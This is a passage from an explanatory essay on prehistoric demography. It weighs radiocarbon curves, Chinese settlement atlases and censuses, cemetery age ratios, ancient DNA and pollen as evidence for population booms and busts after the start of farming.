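Elsewhere, the first crops often made little difference to population. De Souza and Riris (2020), in *Delayed demographic transition following the adoption of cultivated plants*, found that the population of the eastern La Plata Basin and the nearby Atlantic coast grew only some time after people began to grow food. In Korea, millet had little effect on the radiocarbon curve, but the population surged with rice farming. What people grew, and how much they depended on it, may therefore matter more than when they first grew domesticated plants. This fits the long gap between early cultivation and full reliance on farming in many parts of the world.

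South America's dry diagonal is a belt of deserts across the continent. In *Zooming out from archaeological discontinuities*, Barberena et al. (2016) suggested that its population passed through a bottleneck in the middle of the Holocene, the warm period since the last ice age, and then grew rapidly. They used radiocarbon curves to produce hypotheses that could be tested with other evidence, especially genetics. The growth model that Timpson and colleagues later fitted to the region has a much milder dip, followed by growth at only about half the rate that Zahid and colleagues proposed for people everywhere.

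Population may have declined across much of South America in the middle of the Holocene. *Widespread population decline in South America correlates with mid-Holocene climate change* links this decline to climate change, which suggests that populations could fall for reasons unrelated to the failure of early farming.

Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, investigated how common the European pattern was. They combined the dates in XRONOS with ArchaeoGLOBE, a database of expert judgements about past land use, and aligned each region's curve with the start of farming there. In their preliminary results, populations declined after farming began in several widely separated regions, but not everywhere, and the size and timing of the declines varied a lot. They concluded that boom and bust depends on local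 conditions and is not an inherent part of early farming.

That conclusion is plausible, though the method probably exaggerates the variety. Some regions have few dates, and the start of farming in many regions is an expert's estimate. If that estimate is wrong by a thousand years, a population boom caused by farming will seem to come long before or after farming began.

### Growth in Australia without farming

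Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering until Europeans arrived, so Australia is a useful comparison. Johnson and Brook (2011), in *Reconstructing the dynamics of ancient human populations from radiocarbon dates*, found that the population grew over the last 10,000 years, slowly at first and faster in the last 5,000. According to the archaeology site Stone Pages, their estimated growth rate rose from 10% to 40% per thousand years, or from about 0.01% to 0.034% per year.

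This is the kind of acceleration that Kremer's theory predicts, in a place with no farming. But the loss of material over time would also produce it. Under the standard loss formula, an unchanging population would appear to grow by 0.011% a year at 10,000 cal BP and by 0.033% at 2,000 cal BP, almost exactly the same increase. Johnson and Brook corrected for loss, and their simulations suggested that it could not explain the growth, but their result depends heavily on that correction.

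The archaeologist Sean Ulm strongly opposed their conclusion. He later wrote a rival history with Williams and Smith, *Past Aboriginal populations and demographic change using radiocarbon data and time-series analysis*. In this account, the population stayed in the tens of thousands until the end of the ice age, then grew in steps to about 1.15 million. That is average growth of between 0.025% and 0.04% a year over 10,000 years, depending on the starting figure.

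Williams et al. (2015) found rapid expansion across about three quarters of Australia between 9,000 and 6,000 years ago, when the climate was favourable. Much of this falls in the period that Johnson and Brook described as slow. Researchers using the same kind of evidence from Australia thus disagree about whether growth sped up gradually or came in steps, but they agree that foragers could multiply many times over without crops.

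The figure of 1.15 million also affects Kremer's comparison of landmasses. He used a population of 200,000 for Australia in 1500, which gave a density close to what his model predicted. With 1.15 million people, the actual density would be more than four times the prediction.

### When farmers moved in among foragers

One possible answer to Bettinger's puzzle is that farmers grew quickly while they were taking over a region, whatever happened in the long run. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled this stage in Denmark, eastern Iberia and the Japanese island of Kyushu. They adapted equations that ecologists use for competing species. If H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers, then each year

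change in H = γₕH(1 − H/Kₕ) − δₕHF

change in F = γ_fF(1 − F/K_f) + ηδₕHF − δ_fHF

The first term in each line describes growth that slows as the group approaches its carrying capacity, K. Here γ is the growth rate when there is plenty of room, and for farmers it includes migrants from outside the region. The terms containing HF describe the effects of contact between the groups, which are strongest when both are large. Each δ measures how quickly a group loses people because of the other, through violence, disease or moving away. A share η of the foragers lost in this way become farmers.

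To fit the model, a program picked values for these quantities, simulated both populations and drew as many simulated dates as the region had real ones. It added the blurring that calibration causes and compared the resulting curves with the curves from the real dates. After 15,000 attempts, it kept the best 500 sets of values and refined them over several more rounds. The fitted model reproduced the main changes in all three regions.

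| Region | Dates used | Farmers outnumber foragers after | Foragers disappear after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 69 | 175 years (137–213) | 341 years (262–424) |
| Kyushu | 58 | 417 years (315–513) | 523 years (389–651) |
| Denmark | 102 | 458 years (387–527) | 735 years (669–795) |

The brackets give 95% ranges. Farmers began at roughly a seventh of the foragers' numbers in each region. The Danish figure for the foragers' disappearance is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because some foragers remained at the end of the simulated period in 55% of the accepted simulations.

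The regions seem to have reached the same outcome in different ways. In Iberia and Denmark, the estimated growth of the farming population was so fast that Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues think migrants must have contributed. On Kyushu, the farming population grew more slowly and absorbed fewer foragers, and the foragers' decline contributed more to the change. An earlier analysis dated the rise in Kyushu's growth rate to about 715 BC, nearly three centuries after farming arrived. Soils in the south of the island are poorly suited to irrigated rice, which may explain some of the delay.

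With so few dates, most of the individual estimates are very uncertain. The model also can't test whether the farming population grew quickly, because the researchers assumed that it did. They limited the farmers' own growth rate to between 1.5% and 3.5% a year, then added migration. Even at 1.5%, the population would double in 46 years. They limited the foragers' rate to between 0.1% and 2.2%. These ranges come from earlier research and are reasonable, but the fit shows only that rapid growth is compatible with the dates.

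Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues also ended each simulation when the farmers seemed to have reached their carrying capacity, so their model leaves out any later decline. Where migrants contributed to the growth, some of it was only a transfer, since the people who added to Denmark's population had left somewhere else.

### Slow averages and fast changes

Estimates of fast and slow growth can both be correct because they cover different lengths of time. Suppose a region's population quadruples in the 400 years after farming arrives, halves over the next 200 and then stays level for 1,400. During the boom it grows by 0.35% a year. Over the full 2,000 years it only doubles, an average of 0.035% a year. Shennan and colleagues' data contain both patterns. The European dates taken together roughly follow an exponential trend, while individual regions swing above and below it.

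In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) found an even larger gap between short-run and long-run growth among foragers. Censuses and other studies of recent foraging groups give growth rates from 0.26% a year for the !Kung of southern Africa to 2% for the Aché of Paraguay. At 1% a year, a hundred people would become a billion in about 1,600 years. Tax records from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries show such growth ending in crashes among the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland, whose numbers grew by 1–3% a year in good periods. One crash, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth and coincided with complaints about hunger and scarce game.

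Radiocarbon curves would miss most short-term rises and falls in forager populations. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and built a summed curve. The curve showed none of the cycles and followed only the average level around which the population moved. They argue that long-run curves for foragers mostly measure carrying capacity, which depends on how much food the environment produces. If they are right, Zahid and colleagues' figure of 4.11 births per woman may mean very little, because a growth rate of 0.04% could reflect a slowly improving environment rather than the usual balance of births and deaths.

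It also makes Bettinger's puzzle easier to solve. Farming could spread because it let more people live on the same land, and farmers could multiply quickly until they had filled it. Their growth would then fall back towards zero, and an average over several thousand years would include only one such rise. If farming raised population density tenfold, as McEvedy and Jones supposed for Europe, that increase alone would average 0.038% a year over 6,000 years. A long-run average close to 0.04% therefore can't show whether growth was steady or nearly all of it came in one burst.

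This doesn't explain why foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew just as fast without a new source of food. New land and a warmer climate may have supported their growth as farming did in Europe, in which case the matching rates are partly a coincidence. A fairer test would compare long-settled foragers and farmers in similar environments, over the same centuries and with the same correction for the loss of older material.

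The compiled population estimates show a different pattern from the radiocarbon dates. In the figures Kremer used, world population grew by about 0.009% a year from 10,000 to 4000 BC and by 0.08% a year over the following four thousand years. Wyoming and Colorado showed nearly the reverse, with growth of 0.041% a year until about 4000 BC, then a plateau and a decline. The combined population of the 12 western European regions rose above its trend between about 4050 and 3450 BC and then crashed, just as the compiled world total was starting to grow faster. None of these regions represents the whole world, and growth elsewhere could have outweighed their losses. Of all these curves, Johnson and Brook's for Australia is the closest to smooth acceleration, and farming played no part in the growth there.

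## China: dates, settlement counts and censuses

China is the obvious place to look for growth that could have outweighed Europe's losses. It had a large share of the world's people, and farming began early there, in both the north and the south. Archaeologists have surveyed most of the country, and its governments were already counting people in AD 2. If China's population stagnated for thousands of years after farming began, that would be hard to reconcile with a theory in which more people steadily produce faster growth.

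### Biraben's jump and plateau

Even the older compiled estimates don't show steady acceleration. Biraben put China's population at 0.8 million in 4000 BC, 20 million in 2000 BC and 19 million in 400 BC, according to *Spatiotemporal distribution patterns of archaeological sites* (Hosner, Wagner and colleagues, 2016). Growth averaged ln(20/0.8)/2,000, or 0.16% a year, over the first 2,000 years, which doubles a population about every 430 years. Over the next 1,600 years, it averaged slightly below zero.

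These figures show a 25-fold jump followed by a plateau, but none of them comes from a count, and the plateau depends heavily on the last one, 19 million in 400 BC. The Han dynasty registered 59.6 million people in AD 2. If the 400 BC figure is right, the population tripled in four centuries, growing at 0.29% a year, much faster than during the jump. Some of that increase may come from switching from a guess to a count. If the true figure for 400 BC was 30 million, the plateau becomes slow growth of 0.025% a year, and the later growth rate falls to 0.17%.

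Hosner and colleagues made a rough alternative estimate by assuming that China always had a fifth of the world's people, as it did in 2008. This gives 1.4 million in 8000 BC and 28 million in 900 BC, an average growth rate of 0.042% a year. But with a fixed share, China's growth rates are simply those of Biraben's world series. The estimate for 8000 BC is also higher than Biraben's figure for China in 4000 BC.

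### National radiocarbon curves

In *Prehistoric demographic fluctuations in China inferred from radiocarbon data* (2014), Wang, Lu and colleagues compiled the first national database, with 4,656 dates. They summed the dates and compared the curve with climate records. The main expansion began around 7050 BC, after farming had appeared. Population was then high in three periods: 6550–5050 BC, 4550–3050 BC and 2350–850 BC. Wang and colleagues linked all three to warm, wet conditions.

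In this curve, the expansion starts 3,000 years before the jump in Biraben's figures. The three highs, each lasting 1,500 years and separated by gaps of 500 and 700 years, look more like a series of plateaus than steady acceleration. However, Wang and colleagues also found that trends differed between regions, so growth in one place could have offset decline in another.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of human–environmental interactions in China*, added more radiocarbon dates, as well as luminescence dates, which measure how long ago buried mineral grains were last exposed to light. They concluded that farming was probably the main influence on population between about 8000 and 2000 BC, although large climate events also mattered. In the Bronze Age that followed, settlement spread over a wider area even though the climate was cooling. A warm climate may have helped early farmers,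 but it can't have been necessary for all later expansion.

The newest collection, by Qiu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Chronology of early China*, has 7,083 dates from before about AD 120. It builds on Dong's dataset, which extended Wang's, and adds more than 2,500 dates. Because the three collections overlap, agreement between curves drawn from them would not be independent confirmation.

The databank is most useful here for its map of where the dates come from. Most are from northern and northwestern China. The southwest, the Yangtze plain and the southeast have far fewer, partly because their acid soils often destroy the charcoal, seeds and bone used for dating. The standard global correction can't account for this regional loss.

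Research priorities also favoured the north. Chinese archaeologists have long treated the Central Plains, the region around the middle Yellow River, as the place where the country's civilisation began, which drew funding to the region. A national programme, the Xia-Shang-Zhou Chronology Project, used radiocarbon dating to establish when the earliest dynasties ruled, producing extra dates from one region and one part of the Bronze Age. The northwest attracted attention for its links with Central Asia.

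A national radiocarbon curve therefore mostly reflects the north. A long flat stretch in the southern curve might mean that few people lived there, or that few remains survived and few archaeologists paid to have them dated.

### Fifty thousand settlements

Counting settlements avoids some of these problems, because a surveyor can record a village without dating anything in a laboratory. The Chinese government launched national surveys in 1956, 1981 and 2007, and the results appear in provincial atlases. Hosner and colleagues used these atlases to map 51,074 sites dating from about 8000 to 500 BC. Their map covers 25 provinces and municipalities, which make up most of the country, but it leaves out a few areas, including Jiangxi and Guangxi in the south.

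The first clear rise came in the north between about 5000 and 4000 BC. Three provinces along the Yellow River and its tributaries show both this rise and what happened later:

| Province | Sites c. 4250 BC | c. 3750 BC | Just before 2000 BC | Just after 2000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaanxi | 159 | 341 | 2,204 | 11 |
| Shanxi | 26 | 387 | 1,073 | 372 |
| Shandong | 26 | 563 | 1,409 | 314 |
| Total | 211 | 1,291 | 4,686 | 697 |

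From 4250 to 2000 BC, the combined number of sites grew by 0.14% a year, close to the rate in Biraben's figures. It grew by about 0.36% a year in the first five centuries and by 0.07% a year after that. The site counts therefore support a large population increase before 2000 BC, with the fastest growth near the beginning.

Leipe, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Discontinuous spread of millet agriculture in eastern Asia and prehistoric population dynamics*, describe population growth across northern China from 6000 to 2000 BC as "quasi-exponential". They base the population curve on site counts and use radiocarbon dates from millet grains to trace the spread of the crop, which people first cultivated around the Bohai Sea in about 5800 BC. Quasi-exponential growth implies a roughly constant percentage growth rate over the four thousand years, rather than stagnation or an accelerating rate.

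Villages also got bigger, so the number of sites probably understates population growth. In *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement*, Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller (2024) report that the largest settlements in the north covered 10 to 12 hectares before 5000 BC, 15 to 70 hectares around 4000 BC, and hundreds of hectares between 2500 and 2000 BC. At their assumed density of about 50 people per hectare, the largest early villages had 500 or 600 inhabitants, and the largest late settlements had more than ten thousand.

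Stevens and colleagues attribute much of the increase to better crops. They estimate that domestication raised yields by 546% for broomcorn millet and 1,180% for foxtail millet, although some of the underlying figures come from rice. The improvement took thousands of years, and about half of the increase in grain width came after 4000 BC. This is a plausible explanation for the long rise in the north, because farmers could feed more people on the same land as their crops improved.

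### The collapse around 2000 BC

The atlases assign each site to a culture or dynasty, and some of these lasted several times as long as others. A longer period will tend to have more sites even if the population stays the same, so Leipe, Long and colleagues (2020), in *The spread of rice to Japan*, converted Hosner's data into sites per century.

In the north-central region, west of 115° east, the number of sites rose to 1,430 per century by 2000 BC, then quickly fell to about 300 and stayed there for almost a thousand years. It recovered to 650 around 1050 BC but was back down to 430 by 500 BC. The northeast had only 90 sites per century in the middle of the third millennium BC but about 1,060 by the sixth century BC, with only a slight dip after 1950 BC. That is average growth of about 0.13% a year for nearly two thousand years.

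By the end of this period, the north-central region, the northeast and the south together had roughly 1,890 sites per century. In 2000 BC the north-central region alone had 1,430, and the northeast had at least another 90. The national total rose by no more than about a quarter in 1,500 years, or 0.015% a year. This is close to Biraben's plateau, but it combines a collapse in one region with rapid growth in others.

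Adjusting for the length of each period reverses the trend around 2000 BC. In Hosner's original counts for the 13 northern provinces and municipalities that Leipe and colleagues used, the total rises 20%, from 10,194 sites to 12,258. The number of sites per century must have fallen, because the north-central region lost about 1,130 and the northeast never had enough to offset that loss. But the adjusted counts are not clearly right either. The adjustment works well if villages lasted about a century, but it gives a village that lasted through a whole 500-year period only a fifth of the weight it should have in each century.

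Some of the collapse is certainly an error in the data. In the atlas for Henan, the province at the centre of the Central Plains, the number of sites falls from 1,248 to zero. Yet the Erlitou culture, which many archaeologists consider China's first state, built palaces and cast bronze in Henan between about 1950 and 1550 BC. The atlas must have assigned the Erlitou sites to another period or left them out.

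Radiocarbon dates from the same area show no lasting collapse. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Holocene fluctuations in vegetation and human population demonstrate social resilience*, used 754 dates from 89 sites in the Central Plains, most of them from Wang's database. They compared the summed curve of these dates with simulations of a population that grows and then levels off. The curve had four peaks, at 6150–5650, 3650–3050, 2250–2050 and 1850–1450 BC. The dip between the last two peaks lasted only about a century, which is too short for this method to establish reliably.

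The last peak is also suspect because it covers the Erlitou period and the early Shang dynasty. The Xia-Shang-Zhou Chronology Project set out to date these early dynasties, so extra funding could have created a peak or made a real one look larger. A full-coverage survey in the Yiluo valley in Henan does support Ren and colleagues, since it also found a high population in the Erlitou period. They add that the average settlement was larger then than before 2000 BC, so the drop in the number of sites could overstate the drop in population.

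Ren and colleagues have only about a dozen dates per century. They argue that their sample is large enough because it exceeds the usual minimum of 500 dates, which others had proposed for a region 46 times the size, but a smaller region doesn't need fewer dates.

The population may still have declined elsewhere on the Yellow River. The number of sites fell from 2,204 to 11 in Shaanxi and from 1,200 to 49 in Gansu, and classification errors in the atlas are unlikely to explain all of that drop. Hosner and colleagues suggest that people moved northeast, and that plague may have arrived from the steppe with herders and their animals. They call the plague idea hypothetical because nobody had yet found the bacterium's DNA in Chinese remains from the period.

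### Slow growth in the south

In the south, Hosner and colleagues found no noticeable increase in site numbers until after 1500 BC. Site density then rose about sevenfold and roughly doubled again by 1200 BC. Since people in the Yangtze valley had fully domesticated rice by about 5000 BC, this looks like more than three thousand years of farming without much growth.

Much of that flat line may come from the way the atlases classify sites. Most of the southern volumes don't divide the Neolithic into cultures, so they give a single count for thousands of years, which can't show any rise or fall within that period. Zhejiang and Hubei are exceptions. The number of sites tripled in Zhejiang during the third millennium BC and rose about 2.6-fold in Hubei before 2000 BC. It then fell from 180 to 3 in Zhejiang and from 345 to none in Hubei. The two southern provinces with detailed records therefore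 look much more like the Yellow River provinces than like the flat southern average.

Rice farmers may also have left fewer villages for the same number of people. Stevens and colleagues estimate that 50 people needed about 8 hectares of wet rice, compared with 30 to 36 hectares of millet on good northern soil. Once a millet village was farming all the land within walking distance, some of its people had to leave and start another. A rice village could keep growing for longer, so comparing site counts probably underestimates the south's population.

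Radiocarbon dates from the lower Yangtze, the region around modern Shanghai and Hangzhou, show early growth. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of the Wetland Environment on Demographic Development During the Neolithic*, collected 647 dates from 68 sites and corrected for lost material. Their curve rises gradually from about 9000 to 3050 BC, climbs sharply and falls back by 2750 BC, and then tends to decline. Within the region, the centre of population moved from an inland basin to the coastal plain south of the Qiantang River, and later north to the area around Lake Tai. Part of the population may have left the southern plain around 3000 BC, which would look like a collapse in data from that plain alone.

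The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Uncover Patterns of Prehistoric Societal Change in lower Yangtze River Region* (2026) summarises a newer study of the area. It gives the sample as 1,008 dated sites, but this may be the number of dates, since Shao and colleagues had found only 68 such sites five years earlier. The researchers found that population density rose and fell about every 500 years between 10,000 and 3,000 years ago, in step with changes in the summer monsoon. But from about 7,800 to 5,500 years ago it stayed fairly stable even though the climate kept changing. The lead researcher, Xu Deke, attributes this stability to better farming, more varied food sources and changes in social organisation.

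A stable period of 2,300 years could be one of slow growth rather than stagnation. At 0.02% a year, the population would have grown by 58% over that time, which would be hard to notice in a curve that elsewhere rises and falls every few centuries. Shao and colleagues' curve rises gradually through the same period.

Using 885 dates, He and colleagues found a similar cycle in southwest China. The population began to rise sharply around 4250 BC, when people still lived by foraging. Growth sped up around 3350 BC, as millet farming arrived. The population then stayed high from about 3050 to 550 BC, with five main peaks between 440 and 660 years apart.

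Whether these cycles appear depends on the smoothing. A 500-year moving average would remove a regular 500-year cycle, leaving only the trend, while a 200-year average would keep about three quarters of its height. Shao and colleagues smoothed over 200 points, or 200 years if each point is a year. A longer average would make the southwest after 3050 BC look like a steady plateau. A shorter one would show a series of booms and busts, and a researcher who measured from a trough to the next peak would find rapid growth.

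The match between the cycles and the climate should also be interpreted cautiously, because calibration can create the same false peaks in both regions. Some of the wiggles in the calibration curve come from solar changes that may also affect the monsoon, so radiocarbon curves could rise and fall with the climate even if the population did not. A record that doesn't depend on radiocarbon, such as tree-ring dates for buildings, would be better evidence.

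### What the imperial registers counted

Tax and household registers are the main evidence for the two thousand years after the site counts end. The Han registers of AD 2 list 59.6 million people in 12.2 million households, about 4.9 per household. Later dynasties recorded about 16 million people in 280, 53 million in 755 and 60.5 million in 1393. The registered population reached 143 million in 1741 and 313 million in 1794.

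These totals show almost no growth between AD 2 and 1393, but the counts missed many people. Officials counted people to tax them and make them work or fight, so families had good reason to hide. Powerful landowners also kept their dependants off the registers. The count for AD 280 is nearly three quarters lower than the one for AD 2, both because wars had killed a great many people and because they had left the government unable to register many of the survivors.

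Other faults varied by dynasty. Registers from the Song dynasty (960–1279) list only about two people per household, probably because they left out women. After 1393, Ming officials often copied old totals with small changes, which makes the population look flat even if it wasn't. Until 1741 the Qing government mainly recorded *ding*, a tax unit that didn't correspond to a fixed number of people. The registered growth of about 1.5% a year between 1741 and 1794 is too fast to be entirely real, and must partly come from more complete counting.

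Historians have corrected for these problems in very different ways. In *China's GDP Per Capita from the Han Dynasty to Communist Times*, Deng and O'Brien (2016) list the lowest and highest published estimates they found, alongside Maddison's preferred figures. The table gives them in millions.

| Year | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Maddison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 59 |
| 1000 | 66 | 100 | 59 |
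| 1300 | 60 | 86 | 100 |
| 1500 | 51 | 110 | 103 |
| 1600 | 56 | 160 | 160 |
| 1700 | 56 | 160 | 138 |
| 1820 | 361 | 383 | 381 |

Maddison's figure for 1000 is below the range of the other estimates, and his figure for 1300 is above it. His figures show the population growing by 70% between those dates, while the lowest and highest of the other estimates both fall. The low figures for 1500 to 1700 are close to the Ming registers and are probably much too low.

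Depending on the estimates used, China's population changed by an average of between −0.02% and 0.05% a year from AD 1 to 1500, so it is unclear whether it grew at all over that period. From 1500 to 1820 it grew by between 0.37% and 0.63% a year. This is clearly much faster, but the figures for 1600 and 1700 are too uncertain to show when the change began.

The choice of dates matters here as much as smoothing does for radiocarbon curves. Registered population barely changed between AD 2 and 1393, but it grew by 0.25% a year between 280 and 755. The second period starts just after one disaster and ends just before another, the An Lushan rebellion, so its growth rate mostly reflects recovery.

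### Stagnation before growth and after it

China's population could have stagnated when people took up farming, or it could have grown first and stagnated later.

The length of any delay between the start of farming and population growth depends on what counts as farming. People in northern China were using millet about 11,000 years ago, according to *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*. If farming began then, growth started about two thousand years later in Wang's radiocarbon curve, and the first clear rise in the number of northern sites came at least four thousand years later. Hosner and colleagues date the oldest undisputed evidence of fully domesticated millet to around 6000 BC, which shortens the delay before the rise in sites to between one and two thousand years. Stevens and colleagues think domestication finished only around 4300 BC, when the number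 of northern sites was already rising quickly. Mitochondrial DNA suggests a long population expansion that began about 13,000 years ago, before farming, according to *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time*.

For much of the thousands of years between the first cultivation in China and the growth of its population, people grew half-wild plants with low yields and still got much of their food by foraging. It is therefore misleading to describe the whole period as farming without population growth. The delay may have been longer in the south than in the north, but the southern record is too poor to show this with any confidence.

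The case for stagnation after growth is stronger, especially along the middle and upper Yellow River. By 2000 BC, people there had been growing millet for about four thousand years, and their numbers had risen for most of that time. By 500 BC, the north-central region had less than a third as many sites per century as at its peak. Larger towns and badly classified sites probably account for part of the drop, but the earlier steady growth had clearly stopped there, while growth continued in the northeast.

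## Evidence from skeletons, ancient DNA and pollen

Radiocarbon curves and settlement counts depend on how much people left behind and on what archaeologists chose to look for. Skeletons, ancient DNA and pollen have different weaknesses, so if they also show populations surging after farming arrived and then collapsing, faults in the radiocarbon record are less likely to explain the pattern. Most of this evidence comes from Europe.

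### Young people in cemeteries

A population with a high birth rate has many children for every adult, so young people make up a larger share of its dead. The anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel measures this share by dividing the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 by the number aged 5 and over. He leaves out children under five because cemeteries rarely contain as many of them as actually died.

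Bocquet-Appel (2008), in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, arranged 133 cemeteries by the number of years since farming had reached each place. The share of young skeletons rose from about 20% to 30% over the first thousand years. He calls this the Neolithic demographic transition, and estimates that births per woman rose from 5.2 to about 7 (6.8 in his text, 7.2 in his table). Naji and Bocquet-Appel found the same pattern in 62 North American cemeteries, over 600 to 800 years. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a much larger rise for the Levant, from 4.5 to 10 births per woman.

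Bocquet-Appel argues that settled mothers became fertile again sooner after each birth because they used less energy and ate more cereals. He cites the Nunamiut of Alaska, whose fertility rose sharply within a generation when they settled between 1950 and 1965.

More births don't necessarily mean faster growth, because more children may also die. To estimate growth, multiply births per woman by the share of babies who are girls (100 in every 205) and by the share of girls who survive to the average age of childbearing. This gives the number of daughters who replace each woman. Taking its natural logarithm and dividing by 27.5 years, roughly one generation, gives annual growth:

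| Births per woman | Girls surviving to childbearing age | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 39.4% | 0% |
| 7.2 | 39.4% | 1.2% |
| 7.2 | 30.0% | 0.2% |
| 7.2 | 28.5% | 0% |

The first and last rows use Bocquet-Appel's own estimates. He calculated the survival rates by assuming zero growth, so they can't be evidence that the population was stable. He rules out anything like the second row because the population would have become impossibly large. If growth had climbed steadily to 1.2% over a thousand years, there would have been more than 350 times as many people at the end.

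He therefore infers that deaths rose almost as fast as births, probably because of dirty water, diseases from animals and less breastfeeding. His growth rate of 0.1–0.2% a year is the one he considers typical of pre-industrial populations, not a measurement from bones. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes the same theory with early growth of 1–2% a year, about ten times as fast. Growth at that higher rate could have lasted only a few centuries.

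Researchers have also tried to estimate growth directly from the ages at death of skeletons. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates* (Galeta and Pankowská, 2023) shows how much the answer depends on assumed mortality. For a cemetery with 120 skeletons aged five or over for every 100 adults, the estimated growth rate is −0.8% a year if life expectancy was between 18 and 25 years, −0.1% if it was between 18 and 38, and +1.9% if it was between 42 and 74.

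Small samples add more uncertainty. With 50 adult skeletons, the margin of error for the growth rate is 1.4 percentage points either way, and even with 500 it is 0.7 points. Both margins exceed the long-run growth rate of farming societies, which was probably around a tenth of a point or less. When Galeta and Pankowská applied their method to 63 of the European cemeteries Bocquet-Appel had used, their growth estimates averaged 0.61 points lower than those from his formula. They recommend using such ratios only for broad trends across many sites.

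### Cemeteries compared with radiocarbon dates

*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared skeletons from 101 cemeteries with a summed curve of 8,023 radiocarbon dates. The median share of young skeletons was 16% before farming and 27% after it. The correlation between the smoothed cemetery and radiocarbon curves was 0.86, or 0.88 after adjusting for the larger size of farming settlements. The researchers concluded that radiocarbon curves are a valid guide to population.

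The correlation between the number of radiocarbon dates and the share of young skeletons is weaker support than it seems. Smoothing leaves only a few large movements in each curve, and any two such curves that rise when farming arrives will be strongly correlated. The number of dates should also follow population size, while the share of young skeletons should follow births or growth. When a population surges and then shrinks, its growth peaks before its size does.

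The two curves differ after the boom. The radiocarbon curve rises for about 420 years, at 0.17% a year, then falls by a fifth over about 840 years. The share of young skeletons rises for about 720 years and then stays high for almost a thousand more. Women therefore still seem to have been having many children during most of the radiocarbon decline. The population could have shrunk anyway if deaths had overtaken births, so a high share of young skeletons is not a reliable sign of a growing population.

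The cemeteries support a rise in fertility, and probably the boom, but they neither confirm nor rule out the bust. The share of young skeletons dips around 2,000 years after farming arrived, though the dip is within the margin of error. More skeletons would help establish whether the dip is real, but they couldn't measure the population decline, which averaged only 0.024% a year, about a thirtieth of the margin of error for 500 adults.

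### Population size from DNA

Two people's copies of the same stretch of DNA descend from a single copy in some shared ancestor. In a small population that ancestor is usually recent. In an idealised population of N breeding people, the ancestor lived 2N generations ago on average. Geneticists estimate how long ago that ancestor lived from the number of mutations that separate the copies. If many lineages split at about the same date, the population probably began to expand around then.

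Effective population size is the population size that would produce the observed genetic diversity. French, Riris and colleagues, in *A Manifesto for Palaeodemography in the 21st Century*, describe it as an idealised measure equivalent to the number of people who reproduce. It leaves out children and the old, and is lower still if a few men father most of the next generation. It also gives extra weight to periods when the population was small. A population with 10,000 breeding adults for nine generations and 1,000 for one averages 9,100 but has an effective size of only about 5,300.

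Contact between groups can raise estimates of effective population size. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues, 2026) estimated an effective size of about 18,000 for Siberian foragers, with a range from 9,400 to 42,000. These people lived in small, mobile groups but had children with partners from other groups, so the estimate reflects a network spread over a wide area. Geneticists working on Neolithic farmers near Paris used a figure of about 6,000, derived with a different method. Neither figure is a head count, so together they do not show that the foragers outnumbered the farmers three to one.

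Genetic studies disagree about whether populations expanded before or after farming began. Mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, indicates that East Asia's population began expanding about 13,000 years ago, before farming. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes modern genetic diversity as some of the strongest evidence for population growth in the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago.

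Genetic dates for population expansions depend on the assumed mutation rate. If mutations happened 30% faster than geneticists assumed, an expansion dated to 13,000 years ago began 10,000 years ago, after people in northern China had started using millet. The type of DNA also matters, because mitochondrial DNA follows a single line of descent, while a whole genome combines many. French and colleagues also warn that different population histories can produce the same genetic diversity. For example, when two long-separated populations mix, diversity increases even if the total number of people doesn't.

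There may also have been two expansions, one as the ice age ended and another after farming began. Genomes from well-dated skeletons from before and after the transition to farming could help distinguish them. Sampling more living people would help less, because the date would still depend on the mutation rate.

### The Neolithic decline

Between about 3350 and 2950 BC, people in much of northwest Europe stopped building large stone tombs, and their numbers seem to have fallen. Archaeologists call this the Neolithic decline. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues studied it at Bury, 50 km north of Paris, where a communal grave held 316 people (*Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, 2026). The first burials date from around 3200–3100 BC. After a gap of a couple of centuries, people used the grave again until about 2470 BC.

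The researchers recovered enough DNA from 132 people to compare those who lived before the gap with those who lived after it, and found no close relatives between the two groups. The earlier group had varied ancestry, while more than 80% of the later group's ancestry came from farmers from Iberia. In simulations of one continuous population, the amount of DNA shared between the groups never matched the real data, although some mixing remains possible.

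A change of ancestry doesn't prove that the population fell, because newcomers can displace a large population as well as settle in empty land. At Bury, half of the earlier people who had no relatives in the grave already had a high proportion of Iberian ancestry, so migration had started before the gap. The earlier group's effective size had recently shrunk, and forest later grew back in the region, which are better evidence of a decline.

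The ages of the earlier dead are harder to interpret. They include too many young people for a normal population. Seersholm and colleagues suggest war, famine or disease as the cause, but add that rapid population growth could produce the same pattern. The grave is also a biased sample. More than 70% of the people in it were male, so most of the community's women and girls must lie elsewhere.

Pollen is useful here because it doesn't depend on who got a place in a tomb. Lake mud and peat preserve pollen from the surrounding plants, layer by layer. When farmers abandon fields and pasture, tree pollen increases and pollen from grasses and crops declines. The same thing happened after the Black Death. The table sets the pollen results beside the radiocarbon curves that Shennan and colleagues built:

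| Region | Radiocarbon curve | Forest regrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Basin | Crash begins shortly before 3050 BC | 2900–2500 BC |
| Danish islands | First boom ends about 3100 BC | Peaks 3000–2800 BC (Zealand) |
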